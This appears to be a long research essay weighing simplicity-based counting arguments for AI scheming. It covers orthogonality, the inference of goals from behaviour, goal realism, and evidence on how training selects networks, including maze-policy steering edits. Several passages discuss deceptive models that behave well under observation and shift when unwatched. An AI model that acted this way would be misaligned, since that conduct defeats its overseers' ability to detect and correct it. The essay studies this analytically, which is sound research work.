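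Varied tests therefore eliminate narrow programs, but not broadly capable programs that have their goal built into every part. Suppose a paperclip maker has to succeed in thousands of economies, climates and political systems. It will need most of the general knowledge that any ambitious agent needs, perhaps including some knowledge of music if that helps it deal with people. Wentworth's case for a large common core is convincing here. But the paperclip maker could still leave out a few hundred bits that never matter for paperclips, and Wentworth's case doesn't show that every goal lets an agent leave out the same amount. A demanding test makes it likely that most of the machinery cancels, but it doesn't make differences of four bits, or even a hundred, meaningful.

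What the test selects for depends on what it varies. If it keeps each program's goal fixed and changes the circumstances, it selects for general machinery with a goal built in, as the weighting argument requires. If it gives every program a series of new goals, it selects for programs that accept instructions. Such a program may have an excellent general core, but it has no fixed goal to weigh until someone supplies one.

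### Goals that win competitions

While Taylor and Millidge discuss how goals and machinery fit together in one agent, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace considers competition between agents in the 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, but argues that agents which value intelligence, open options and better world models for their own sake have a Darwinian advantage over agents with narrow goals. The long-run winners would therefore seek more intelligence rather than fill the universe with paperclips.

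One argument is that a narrow goal is a burden, so competitors without one might outperform a paperclip maximizer. The maximizer has to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to reject modifications that would make its motives more adaptive. The essay also argues that intelligence is useful in many niches, unlike evolved traits such as claws, which are useful in one. As further evidence, lumpenspace notes that human drives have expanded beyond their original objects. For example, an urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the cosmic microwave background.

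All of this concerns which goals survive competition, and a random draw involves none. Suppose the goal of making paperclips takes 10 extra bits to specify and the goal of intelligence for its own sake takes 14. The draw then favours paperclips by 16 to 1. If agents of both kinds later compete, and the intelligence seekers multiply 1% faster per generation, they catch up after 279 generations. So the draw can favour paperclips even if intelligence seekers multiply faster afterwards. The essay's claim would affect the draw only if the competence test included winning such a competition. Programs with different goals would then pass at different rates, and we would have to multiply their weights by those rates.

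Reuse may be a separate reason to expect intelligence-related goals in a random draw. If a core already measures its own prediction errors, specifying "make better predictions" as its goal could take only a few extra bits. But the same is true of any other quantity the core tracks, including many unrelated to becoming smarter. The argument would also need an estimate of the extra bits, which nobody has made.

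Several readers of lumpenspace's essay objected that it argued against something the orthogonality thesis does not claim. One wrote that even the strong form is about designing a mind from scratch with a deep understanding of intelligence, and that competition obviously makes some goals more likely than others. Taylor replied that the essay distinguishes the versions and disputes only the stronger one. People do seem to be confused about this. In an informal poll mentioned in the discussion, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for switching between this claim and the much safer claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. The weighting argument supports neither claim of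 independence, since it gives different goals very different probabilities, and these can change with the core.

Other replies dispute the claim about survival. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, and that huge numbers of simple, quickly changing agents might outcompete a few very smart ones. Another added that thinking takes energy, so selection also works against unnecessary intelligence. The outcome could be simple machines that spread through space like locusts and consume whatever they find. Taylor answered that humans, despite using more energy, have abilities that ants lack, and that the winning side in a conflict would probably combine several levels of intelligence. lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the world, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could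 adapt. These are all arguments from analogy. According to the essay, its case would fail if agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat intelligence seekers in complex environments.

The essay also suggests that a system clever enough to take over the world would notice that its goal is only an accident of training. A commenter replied that the system could notice this and not care. People know that their values are products of evolution and keep them anyway.

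Lumpenspace calls one objection the real crux. A system with a narrow goal may need to win only once, because it might gain permanent control before competition has had time to weed out goals like its own. Lumpenspace answers that staying in control would take great intelligence, since the system would have to repair itself, supervise its descendants and prepare for threats it cannot foresee. But a paperclip maximizer could do all of that for the sake of paperclips. If a system takes control early and keeps its goal, competition has little influence on what that goal is, and the odds at the start matter much more.

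## Whether a program has one goal to separate out

The derivation assumes that every program that passes the competence test is a pair, made up of a core and a goal specification. The examples so far have stated which goal each program has. But a program written by coin toss has no label stating its goal, so we need a way to decide which goal its weight should count towards. We could decide by looking at what the program does or at what its code contains, but both methods have difficulties.

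### Many goals for one behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. They usually assume that the agent pursues its reward perfectly, or perfectly apart from random noise. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions typically fit the same behaviour even under this assumption. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the agent's preferences.

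Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where we don't know how well an agent plans. A policy π assigns an action to every situation. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. One possible planner returns π whatever the reward function is, so every reward function is part of some compatible pair, and behaviour alone can't rule any of them out.

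Take the program from the earlier example, which has a map of 1,024 towns and always drives to Seattle. The natural pair is a good route planner and a reward for arriving in Seattle. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that would produce exactly the same trips:

1. The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this reading, the program has no preferences and drives to Seattle by reflex.
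2. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for the road that π picks and 0 for any other road, so the program values each turn for its own sake and is indifferent to arriving.
3. The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is -1 for the road that π picks and 0 for any other, so the program always does what it likes least.

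We can also reverse the natural pair, so that the reward is -1 for arriving in Seattle and the planner finds the best route to wherever the reward is lowest. More observation doesn't help us choose between these pairs, because they all produce the same behavior in every situation.

### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

One might expect Occam's razor to favour the natural pair. If roads sometimes close, a table of turns is no longer a shorter alternative. The natural pair takes 44,970 bits, of which the map and search procedure take 44,960 and the destination takes 10.

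A program that prints the natural pair can also run the planner on the reward to get π, then put π into one of the degenerate pairs. The instructions for this are short and the same for every policy. The greedy planner, for instance, is a loop that remembers the best action it has found so far. If the instructions take 50 bits, each degenerate pair takes at most 45,020. Every compatible pair is enough to reproduce π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest compatible pair. Reversing a pair takes even fewer bits, since it requires little more than two minus signs.

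Taken at face value, a fifty-bit advantage would make the natural pair 2^50 times as probable if programs were generated by coin tosses. But the size of the constant depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which these basic operations have short programs.

For humans, the natural pair is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to say where and by how much people fall short of their own goals. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include such details, but the degenerate pairs can omit them. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong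 and Mindermann conjecture that a verdict on someone's rationality therefore contains information that isn't in the person's behaviour. If these verdicts add 1,000 bits to the natural pair, a simplicity prior favours each degenerate pair over it by about 2^1,000 to 1.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, and that people who agree about each other's motives must already share some. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem with language models. We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from that. With a language model, we often know neither the goals nor the beliefs.

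The competence test supplies one such assumption, that a competent optimizer has to score high on its own goal. This removes the anti-greedy and reversed pairs, in which the program always gets the worst possible score. It doesn't remove the zero-reward pair, in which the program can't do badly, or the greedy pair, in which the program gets the highest possible reward at every turn. To exclude these, the test has to specify which goals count, for example only goals about where the car ends up.

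### What the code adds

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows only the policy, but the draw gives us the whole program. The relative odds of two program texts depend only on their lengths, no matter how we label their parts.

The labels matter once we describe this as a result about goals. On the greedy reading, all programs have the same tiny core, and nearly all of the million bits belong to the goal. This makes the premise of a shared core trivially true and keeps the odds at about 16 to 1, but each "goal" is a complete list of what to do in every situation. On the indifferent reading, each program is its own core and all of them have the same empty goal, so there are no different goals for the formula to compare. Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore doesn't change the arithmetic, but it shows that simplicity and competence aren't enough to make the arithmetic a statement about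 goals in the ordinary sense.

Armstrong's later post *Learning human preferences* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what it does in every situation, white-box knowledge covers its algorithm, and structured white-box knowledge also includes what the algorithm's parts mean. According to the post, simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from behaviour, but not for inferring what its parts mean. If two modules both take in observations and feed into the choice of action, we could call either one "beliefs" and the other "preferences". We could also shrink both until they only pass information along, and assign everything else to the module that selects actions. This last labelling is nearly the same as the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't require specifying the boundaries between modules.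 The post proposes adding assumptions about structure, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

The weighting argument already assumes that we can hold the core fixed and vary the goal. We could therefore call a part of a program its goal specification if replacing only that part makes the program equally competent at something different. In the route planner, replacing ten bits sends the car to Denver. We can see this from the original program's code, but not from its trips. The test picks out the destination whether the program maximizes a score or minimizes a cost, so it also deals with the minus signs. A commenter on the post similarly argues that separating a hockey team's preferences from its skill makes it easy to say what changes when the teams switch sides for the second period.

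Someone could still insist that the ten bits are part of a reflex, so the test is a convention. The test also doesn't cover programs without a replaceable part. Another commenter asks what we should do if a robot's preferences are something onlookers calculate from many of its variables, and no part of the robot corresponds to them.

### Trading beliefs against values

A different ambiguity arises in programs that calculate expected utility. Let P(w) be the probability that the program assigns to world w, and U(a,w) the utility of taking action a in that world. The program takes the action with the highest expected utility:

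EU(a) = sum over w of P(w) × U(a,w)

Now choose any positive number f(w) for each world. Multiply the world's probability by f(w) and divide all utilities in that world by f(w). The new probabilities may not add up to one, so divide them by their total, Z. The factors f(w) cancel in every term of the sum, and the new expected utility is

EU'(a) = EU(a) / Z

Every action's expected utility has shrunk or grown by the same factor, so the ranking of the actions is unchanged. (This assumes that the action doesn't influence which world is the real one.)

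Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* gives an example with a fork in the road. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a nasty swamp and the right path to a fairly nice village. The first agent in the table has Demski's probabilities and utilities. For the second agent, we multiply the probability of Right World by 3 before rescaling, and divide the utilities there by 3.

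| | Left World | Right World |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| First agent: utility of going left, going right | 1, -1 | -1/2, 1/2 |
| Second agent: probability | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Second agent: utility of going left, going right | 1, -1 | -1/6, 1/6 |

For the first agent, going left has an expected utility of 1/2 - 1/4 = 1/4, and going right has -1/4. For the second, the values are 1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8 and -1/8. Both go left, although the second agent is much more confident of being in Right World and cares much less about what happens there.

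New evidence doesn't make the two agents act differently either. Suppose they see a signpost that is three times as likely to stand in Right World as in Left World. The first agent's probability of Right World rises to 3/4 and the second's to 9/10. Going left now has an expected utility of -1/8 for the first and -1/20 for the second, so both go right.

A commenter on Demski's post notes that finance uses this trade in practice. Suppose a market crash has a 10% probability, and an investor values a dollar twice as much in a crash as otherwise. The investor will accept the same small bets as someone who values all dollars equally and thinks the probability of a crash is about 18%. Traders price derivatives with these adjusted probabilities, called risk-neutral probabilities.

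Demski credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, and a later version to Vladimir Nesov. In Demski's more general form, the transformation can change even the connection between actions and worlds. After one such transformation of the fork example, going left becomes evidence of being in Right World, yet the agent makes the same choice. One reader was not convinced that probability and utility are inseparable, and preferred to justify probabilities by the consistency of beliefs alone before introducing utilities. Demski acknowledges that some axiom systems rule the transformation out, but thinks that is cheating.

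In *The obliqueness thesis*, Taylor uses the trade between beliefs and values to argue against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Beliefs surely depend on intelligence, so if we can move part of an agent's beliefs into its values, its values are unlikely to be independent of intelligence. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one about agents that lose money through inconsistent preferences. A commenter also doesn't see how expected-utility theory could support orthogonality, because the theory only weakly constrains the combination of beliefs and values, and other constraints may exist.

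Track records could also tell beliefs and values apart. If travellers come to the fork many times and half of the trips are in Right World, a probability of 3/4 is wrong. A competence test that checks a program's predictions as well as its actions would then determine the probabilities, and the utilities would follow from its choices. This test is harder to apply to events that happen at most once. If a program takes no precautions against an unprecedented disaster, it may assign the disaster a tiny probability or a tiny disutility. The probability would normally belong to the core and the disutility to the goal specification, so the same bits could count as part of either.

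### Are goals causes or summaries of behaviour?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reject counting arguments partly because they distrust the principle of indifference. They also object that counting goals makes sense only if a goal exists in the system and explains its behaviour, a view they call goal realism. They defend the opposing view, goal reductionism, which holds that a system has many habits that different situations trigger, and that a goal is a description of this behaviour that people may or may not find convenient. They also cite Millidge's argument that separating goals from machinery is inefficient.

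The main example is a hospital planner with an explicit objective. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. What the system does depends as much on which plans the language model tends to propose as on the objective of avoiding lawsuits.

Suppose one plan in ten is an unusually careful operation, and one in 10,000 has the staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The classifier gives the cleaning plan the best score and the careful operation the second best. With 20 proposals, there is an 88% chance that at least one is a careful operation and only a 0.2% chance that one is the cleaning plan. With 100,000 proposals, the cleaning plan is almost certain to appear and be chosen. More search makes the system exploit the classifier's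 mistakes, but Belrose and Pope argue that it would not make the system blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling operations. A classifier trained on ordinary medical plans doesn't rate a plan that mentions blackmail as safe.

The example is a good reason not to infer a system's goal from the name of one of its parts, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of a separable goal specification. An engineer could swap the classifier for one that estimates costs, and the system would then look for plans that seem cheap. The original classifier specifies "a low score from this classifier", which can differ greatly from "few lawsuits". In the weighting argument, the extra bits are those of the actual classifier, which is probably much longer than a short phrase about lawsuits. If the language model's habits also influence which outcomes the system brings about, part of what we would call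 the system's goal is in the supposed core.

Belrose and Pope also think realists expect goals to be too precise. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies aims at flies or at small black dots, since either aim would feed it equally well. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope side with Alex Rosenberg, who answers that the frog has no exact inner goal for selection to get right.

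Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same difficulty for attempts to measure goals. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or only to have it. They see no general way to distinguish a goal from the same goal with an added condition, either from behaviour or from internal states. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model of agents fits the system.

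This ambiguity is less serious for random programs. Suppose "eat cheese" takes 10 bits, "eat cheese before midnight" takes 14, and the test never includes cheese after midnight. Both programs pass, and we know the first is 16 times as probable. If we can read the code, we can also check whether it contains the condition. So simplicity helps us choose between two specifications in the same slot, but not decide what the slot is. What the program counts as cheese may still have no exact English translation.

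Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that goals sometimes do explain people's behavior. Someone may buy a plane ticket to New York because they want to be there and have worked out that the flight will take them. They represent the goal and reason from it, so it can't just be a description that an observer adds afterwards. Carlsmith agrees that if AI systems have goals only in a weak, descriptive sense, deliberate deception becomes a much stranger hypothesis. But a system that plans as explicitly as the traveller has a goal in a stronger sense.

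Wentworth made a different objection, that a reductionist doesn't have to reduce goals to behaviour and could just as scientifically identify a goal with some mechanism inside the system. Belrose and Pope had anticipated this in a footnote, arguing that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, because a change that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences.

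The reversed pair is a counterexample to the claim about consequences. Suppose one driver program stores a positive reward for reaching Seattle and maximizes reward, while another stores a negative reward for reaching Seattle and minimizes reward. They drive identically. If an engineer replaces both planners with a standard one that maximizes reward, the first program still drives to Seattle and the second avoids it. The difference between the stored rewards therefore matters to anyone who modifies the programs, and it would matter to an assistant that read the reward and tried to help. Belrose and Pope could count such modifications among the possible situations, but then they would be talking about mechanisms too.

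Wentworth's position requires an identifiable mechanism, and whether a given system has one is an empirical question. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes this point about beliefs, arguing that even if an algorithm only minimizes a numerical error, some of its internal states could come to play the role of beliefs as a by-product. Wentworth thinks the conclusion about goals is probably mostly true of language models and false of humans.

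### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Both sides may be right about different systems. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness from messy goal-directedness. A clean system has a goal slot and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in it. A messy system pursues goals through a "tangled kludge of locally-activated heuristics, impulses, desires, and so on", and it is hard to say which parts are final goals, which are intermediate goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and isn't fully clear about the distinction himself.

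Humans are probably somewhere in the middle. A person given a description of an unfamiliar task can often work out a decent way to do it on the first attempt. But a person may also have no desire for cookies until they walk past the jar, and then take one before they notice. An experienced bond trader relies on rules of thumb that work better than reasoning explicitly about each trade but would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith therefore expects that even somewhat superhuman AI systems may stay messy to some extent.

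In a messy system, a new goal can change how capable the system is. Carlsmith imagines two equally strong and intelligent applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work itself. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob handles the animals more gently and is distracted by horror. To make Bob as good at the job as Fred while keeping Bob's goal, we would have to change more than the part of his mind that specifies the goal. When we compare program lengths, all of these changes count toward the extra bits for Bob's goal.

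This could affect the comparison between deceptive and aligned systems. A model that only has to respond well to short requests might do so largely by habit. A deceptive model has to behave well because it calculates that doing so will serve its goal later, and it has to be able to drop its habits when that calculation changes. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that deception requires a somewhat cleaner kind of goal-directedness than the alternatives. If so, the aligned model could rely on machinery that the deceptive one can't, and the *n* + *m* bits in Hubinger's formula would no longer cancel.

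### A thermostat, a route planner and a bundle of habits

A thermostat turns on the heater when its sensor reads less than 20 degrees. It passes the replacement test, since changing the stored number to 22 makes it as good at keeping the room at 22 as it was at 20. But it is unclear what else we learn by calling this a goal. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" predicts the same actions as "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" until someone puts ice on the sensor. The greedy reading, in which the thermostat values flipping the switch at the right moments, takes hardly any more bits to specify than either. A goal realist can point to the stored number, and a reductionist can answer that the rule for the switch already explains everything the thermostat does.

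The goal is more useful for predicting and explaining what the route planner does. If a bridge closes, we can predict, without knowing the details of the search, that the car will take another road to Seattle. The stored destination also explains the new route, as the traveller's goal explains the plane ticket in Carlsmith's example. The degenerate pairs still fit every trip, but they don't explain why changing the same ten bits redirects the car in all 1,024 towns. If the planner multiplies the probability of a closure by a penalty for delay, beliefs can still be traded against values. A 10% chance of a 60-point penalty and a 20% chance of a 30-point penalty both add 6 points to a route. A record of past closures would show which probability is right.

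The bundle of habits is a table that lists one road for each town, and it works only while every road is open. Suppose the entries lead to Seattle from 600 of the towns and to Portland from the other 424. No single part of the program contains a destination. We could say it has two goals, that its goal is Seattle but it makes many mistakes, or that it has no goal. A reductionist can accept any of these as a summary, depending on which trips matter. But to add the program's weight to a total for Seattle or for Portland, we would have to choose one of these summaries.

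How much this matters depends on how common such programs are among those that pass the test. In the running example, the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the 10-bit goal over the 14-bit goal. Suppose programs without a definite goal have 5% of the surviving weight, and the two goals share the rest in that ratio. Assigning the whole 5% to the 10-bit goal makes the odds about 17 to 1, while assigning it to the 14-bit goal makes them about 8 to 1. If programs without a definite goal have half of the weight, assigning it all to the 14-bit goal makes that goal slightly more likely. A test with many unfamiliar situations would eliminate a simple table like this one, but it could let through a large set of flexible habits that still has no replaceable goal.

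## What trained networks show

Developers choose the structure of a neural network, fill it with random numbers, called parameters, and then adjust them in many small steps that reduce the network's errors on training data. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The weighting argument applies to trained systems only if SGD picks networks in roughly the same proportions as choosing the bits of a program at random would. The argument also assumes that a new goal leaves the capability core intact, which researchers can check by altering a trained network and watching what it does.

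### Random parameters and simple functions

We can repeat the coin-toss experiment with a network by drawing all its parameters at random from the distribution used to initialize training. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) defines P(f) as the probability that such a network computes the function f. P(f) is the total probability of all parameter settings that produce f, just as the probability of a string under random programs is the total probability of all programs that output it.

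*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured P(f) for functions that take seven bits as input and answer 0 or 1. Such a function is a list of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 of them, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers drew the parameters of a ten-layer network 100 million times. Because true description length cannot be computed, they estimated a function's complexity from how well its list of answers compresses. With typical settings, P(f) was roughly proportional to 2^(-K(f)), so each extra bit of complexity made a function about half as probable.

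The number of functions roughly doubles with each added bit of complexity, while the weight of each function roughly halves, so the two effects cancel, as they can for classes of goals. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. If we picked uniformly at random from all 2^128 functions instead, we would almost never get a simple one.

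To test whether this bias makes networks generalize, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by spreading the starting parameters eight times as widely. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but that no longer made up for how few of them there are. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 answers, and a learner that is equally likely to pick any of them does no better than chance on the rest. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

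The exact penalty per bit matters much more for an argument about a large class of goals than for one about two particular goals. If P(f) were proportional to 2^(-0.9 K(f)), the odds between the 10-bit goal and the 14-bit goal in the running example would fall only from 16:1 to about 12:1. But all functions of 100 bits together would outweigh all functions of 20 bits by a factor of 2^8, or 256, where before the two groups were equal.

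### Does SGD follow the same odds?

Random sampling would be a poor guide if SGD had strong preferences of its own. For a network that gets every training answer right, Mingard and colleagues start from the following estimate, averaged over training sets:

probability of learning f ∝ P(f) × (1 - ε(f))^m

Here m is the number of training examples and ε(f) is the fraction of all inputs on which f is wrong. Suppose a function is wrong on 16 of the 128 inputs. It fits 64 random training examples with a probability of (7/8)^64, or about one in 5,000, which is equivalent to adding a little over 12 bits to its description. If its description is 20 bits shorter than that of the correct function, the network is still more likely to learn the wrong one. This fits the experiment, where the strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target. In the same way, a network could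 be more likely to learn a short goal that is slightly wrong than a longer correct one.

The researchers grouped functions by complexity and compared the predictions with 1,000 training runs for each setting. The predictions closely matched the training runs for simple and complex targets and for different amounts of data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had already compared individual functions. It found that two variants of SGD arrive at them about as often as random sampling does, with some signs that SGD and random sampling can diverge. According to Mingard and colleagues, the more careful comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* covers many data sets and network designs and also finds rough agreement.

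This is good evidence about small networks that classify inputs. For two standard image datasets, the probabilities were too hard to calculate, so Mingard and colleagues could only show that a weaker bias goes with worse generalization. They also think that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the training method adds to the bias in random parameters. The experiments support a penalty of about one bit per bit for whole functions. They don't measure the penalty for the part of a function that specifies a goal, because a list of 128 answers has neither a core nor a goal.

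Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random parameters would behave like a trained language model. They started from the trained parameters of Pythia 31M, a small model with about 31 million parameters, and moved away in many random directions until the model's predictions changed noticeably. They used these distances to estimate how much of the space of parameters behaves like the trained model, which put the chance at about one in 10^360,000,000.

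That is a description length of roughly 1.2 billion bits. This estimate measures how surprising the model is relative to the starting distribution. It is not the length of the shortest program that behaves like the model, since storing 31 million parameters at 32 bits each takes only about 990 million bits. The simplest version of the method is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude. The improved version does better, but nobody knows how close it comes to the true value. Neither version could detect a difference of four bits, or even four thousand, between two goals.

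Some differences in volume are large enough to detect. Scherlis and Belrose used the method of Goldstein and colleagues to train an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters that generalizes badly. At the end of training, this network occupied less volume in parameter space than a normally trained one, so random sampling would favour the normal network. Bad networks of this kind often lie close to good ones in parameter space, and their smaller volume might explain why SGD misses them. But the bad network had the larger volume for much of the run, and its volume dropped below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps.

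Scherlis and Belrose doubt that SGD picks parameters exactly as random sampling would. In a simple model of training, the parameters settle much faster in directions where the error rises steeply than in nearly flat ones, which distorts the probabilities on a small scale. They find it more plausible that SGD ends up in each large region of good networks roughly in proportion to the region's volume. The core could still cancel under this weaker claim if networks with different goals lie in different regions. If two goals are similar enough to share a region, the weaker claim can't be used to compare their odds.

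### Networks are not Turing machines

Belrose helped develop this measure of volume but rejects random programs as a model of training. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose sees no reason for conclusions about Turing machines, the idealized computers behind the theory, to apply to neural networks. Belrose might agree that a simplicity prior over all programs leads to scheming, but takes this as a reason not to model deep learning with such a prior. Belrose isn't convinced by arguments about parameters either, though they deserve to be taken more seriously.

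Hubinger answered that the formalism can be adapted to networks in many ways, that most of them seem to leave the conclusion unchanged, and that anyone who disagrees is welcome to present a concrete model with a different result. Another participant objected that someone can point out a model's faults without having a better one. That seems logically right to me, and the model needs more support here because the argument depends on the particular number of bits, not just on a general preference for simplicity.

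The coding theorem limits a string's probability from above and below, so strings with short programs are common and other strings are rare. The established result for networks is only an upper limit on P(f), which means complicated functions must be rare but simple ones need not be common. A universal machine can run any short program, but a network with a fixed number of layers may have no easy way to carry out a computation that takes two lines of code.

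Networks also seem biased towards some kinds of simplicity over others. Belrose and Pope point to a bias towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. A very short program can check whether a string of 100 bits contains an even number of 1s, but flipping any single bit reverses the answer, so this bias counts heavily against that function. Belrose and Pope argue that the bias also counts against deceptive models, which have to change their behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that they are no longer being watched. Carlsmith, replying to their essay, considers the related idea that training favours models that behave similarly in training and afterwards. A schemer's actions may change, but it pursues the same goal throughout, so it isn't obvious whether training would favour consistent actions or consistent goals.

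Training may instead favour functions with a small norm, which is roughly a measure of size. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and is trained on a single example in which the inputs 1 and 2 should give 1. The weights 1 and 0 fit and are easy to write down, but gradient descent that starts with both weights at zero ends at 0.2 and 0.4, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If large networks work like this, training could be more likely to produce a goal that requires many tiny adjustments than one that requires a single large change, even if the second has a much shorter description.

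People also mean different things by the simplicity of a network. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language like Python from the number of parameters the network uses to implement it. Hubinger's argument relies on code length. Carlsmith prefers parameter count, because parameters are a resource that SGD has to allocate. The weighting argument depends on code length tracking how likely training is to produce a given network, and the experiments on 128-answer functions are the best evidence that it sometimes does.

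### The path that training takes

Unlike a random draw, SGD reaches its final network through a long series of small changes. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a model that learns to collect gold coins. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" happens to be the simplest long-term goal for a model that understands the world. If only simplicity matters, training should tend to produce a hydrogen maximizer, even though hydrogen played no role in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. In most stories about how a schemer might arise, its goal, such as getting gold things over all time, has some connection to what training rewarded.

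Suppose the hydrogen goal takes 5 extra bits and the gold goal takes 25. A random draw then favours hydrogen by a factor of 2^20, about a million to one. But if the model comes to value gold early because that earns reward, and no series of small improvements leads from gold to hydrogen, SGD may never produce the hydrogen maximizer. Perhaps training also makes gold easier to specify, since the model has to represent it so often. That would bring the two accounts closer together, but as Carlsmith notes, the same effect would make the developers' intended goal easier to specify too.

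The agreement between SGD and random sampling in small networks suggests that the path training takes does not always matter. But those networks started from random parameters and learned one fixed task. Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then train it further to behave in a certain way. The second stage starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, so the likely outcomes depend on which solutions are near that network, even if random sampling would favour others.

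### How an edit limits the extra bits

If researchers can redirect a trained network with a small edit, they have found a short description of a new competent program. It consists of the old network, the edit, and instructions for applying it:

length for the new goal ≤ length of the old network + bits in the edit + fixed instructions

This is the earlier bound for programs with a replaceable goal, except that a measured edit replaces the assumed slot. We have to count the full description of the edit, including which numbers to change and their new values. The bound applies only if the edited network passes the competence test for its new goal.

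If an edit takes 31 bits and the instructions take 200, the program for the new goal is at least 2^-231 times as probable as the old network's program. As before, this bound is too loose to confirm odds of 16 to 1, and a random draw might still be more likely to produce a much shorter specialized program that doesn't contain the same core.

The bound is also relative to the whole network, which contains more than a core. For example, a program could store two goals of 5,000 bits each and a switch that selects one of them. Changing the switch takes one bit, but adding either goal to a core that contains neither could take 5,000. A tiny edit may therefore mean that the new goal takes few bits to specify, or only that training has already put it in the network.

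### A cheese in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner. In 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between them, three measures of distance predicted its choice 82% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the cheese. The network apparently had at least two goals, and how near the cheese was helped determine which one it followed.

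About halfway through, the network has 128 grids of 16 by 16 activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from its input. In 11 of these grids, high values mark the position of the cheese. When the researchers set a single activation in one grid to 5.5, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze. Fifteen bits can specify which of the 32,768 activations at this stage to change, and another 16 would be plenty for its new value. If the grid and the value stay the same for every destination, only the 8 bits for the position depend on the goal.

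This closely resembles the route planner with its 10-bit destination, but the control was only partial. The network sometimes didn't head for the edited location, just as it sometimes doesn't head for real cheese, and places far from its usual route to the top right corner were harder to reach. On small mazes, the average probability per step of following the direct path to the chosen square was 0.65 with one edited activation and 0.70 with one in each of the 11 grids. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to its location. The edited network would fail a strict competence test for many destinations, and the bound wouldn't hold for those.

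It is also unclear whether the edit changes a goal, since the grids may only record where the cheese is. If someone swapped the labels of Seattle and Denver on the route planner's map, the car would drive to Denver with its destination still set to Seattle. Similarly, the edit could give the network a false belief about where the cheese is without changing its goal. That would be a change to the core, and we would not learn from it how many bits it takes to make the network pursue something other than cheese.

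### Three keys and a gem

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the maze study to an agent with several targets. In its game, the agent has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order, and then a gem. The network has five convolutional layers, which process images, and it mastered the game in about 800 million training steps. With all the locks removed, so that the agent could go anywhere, it still took the blue key 93% of the time.

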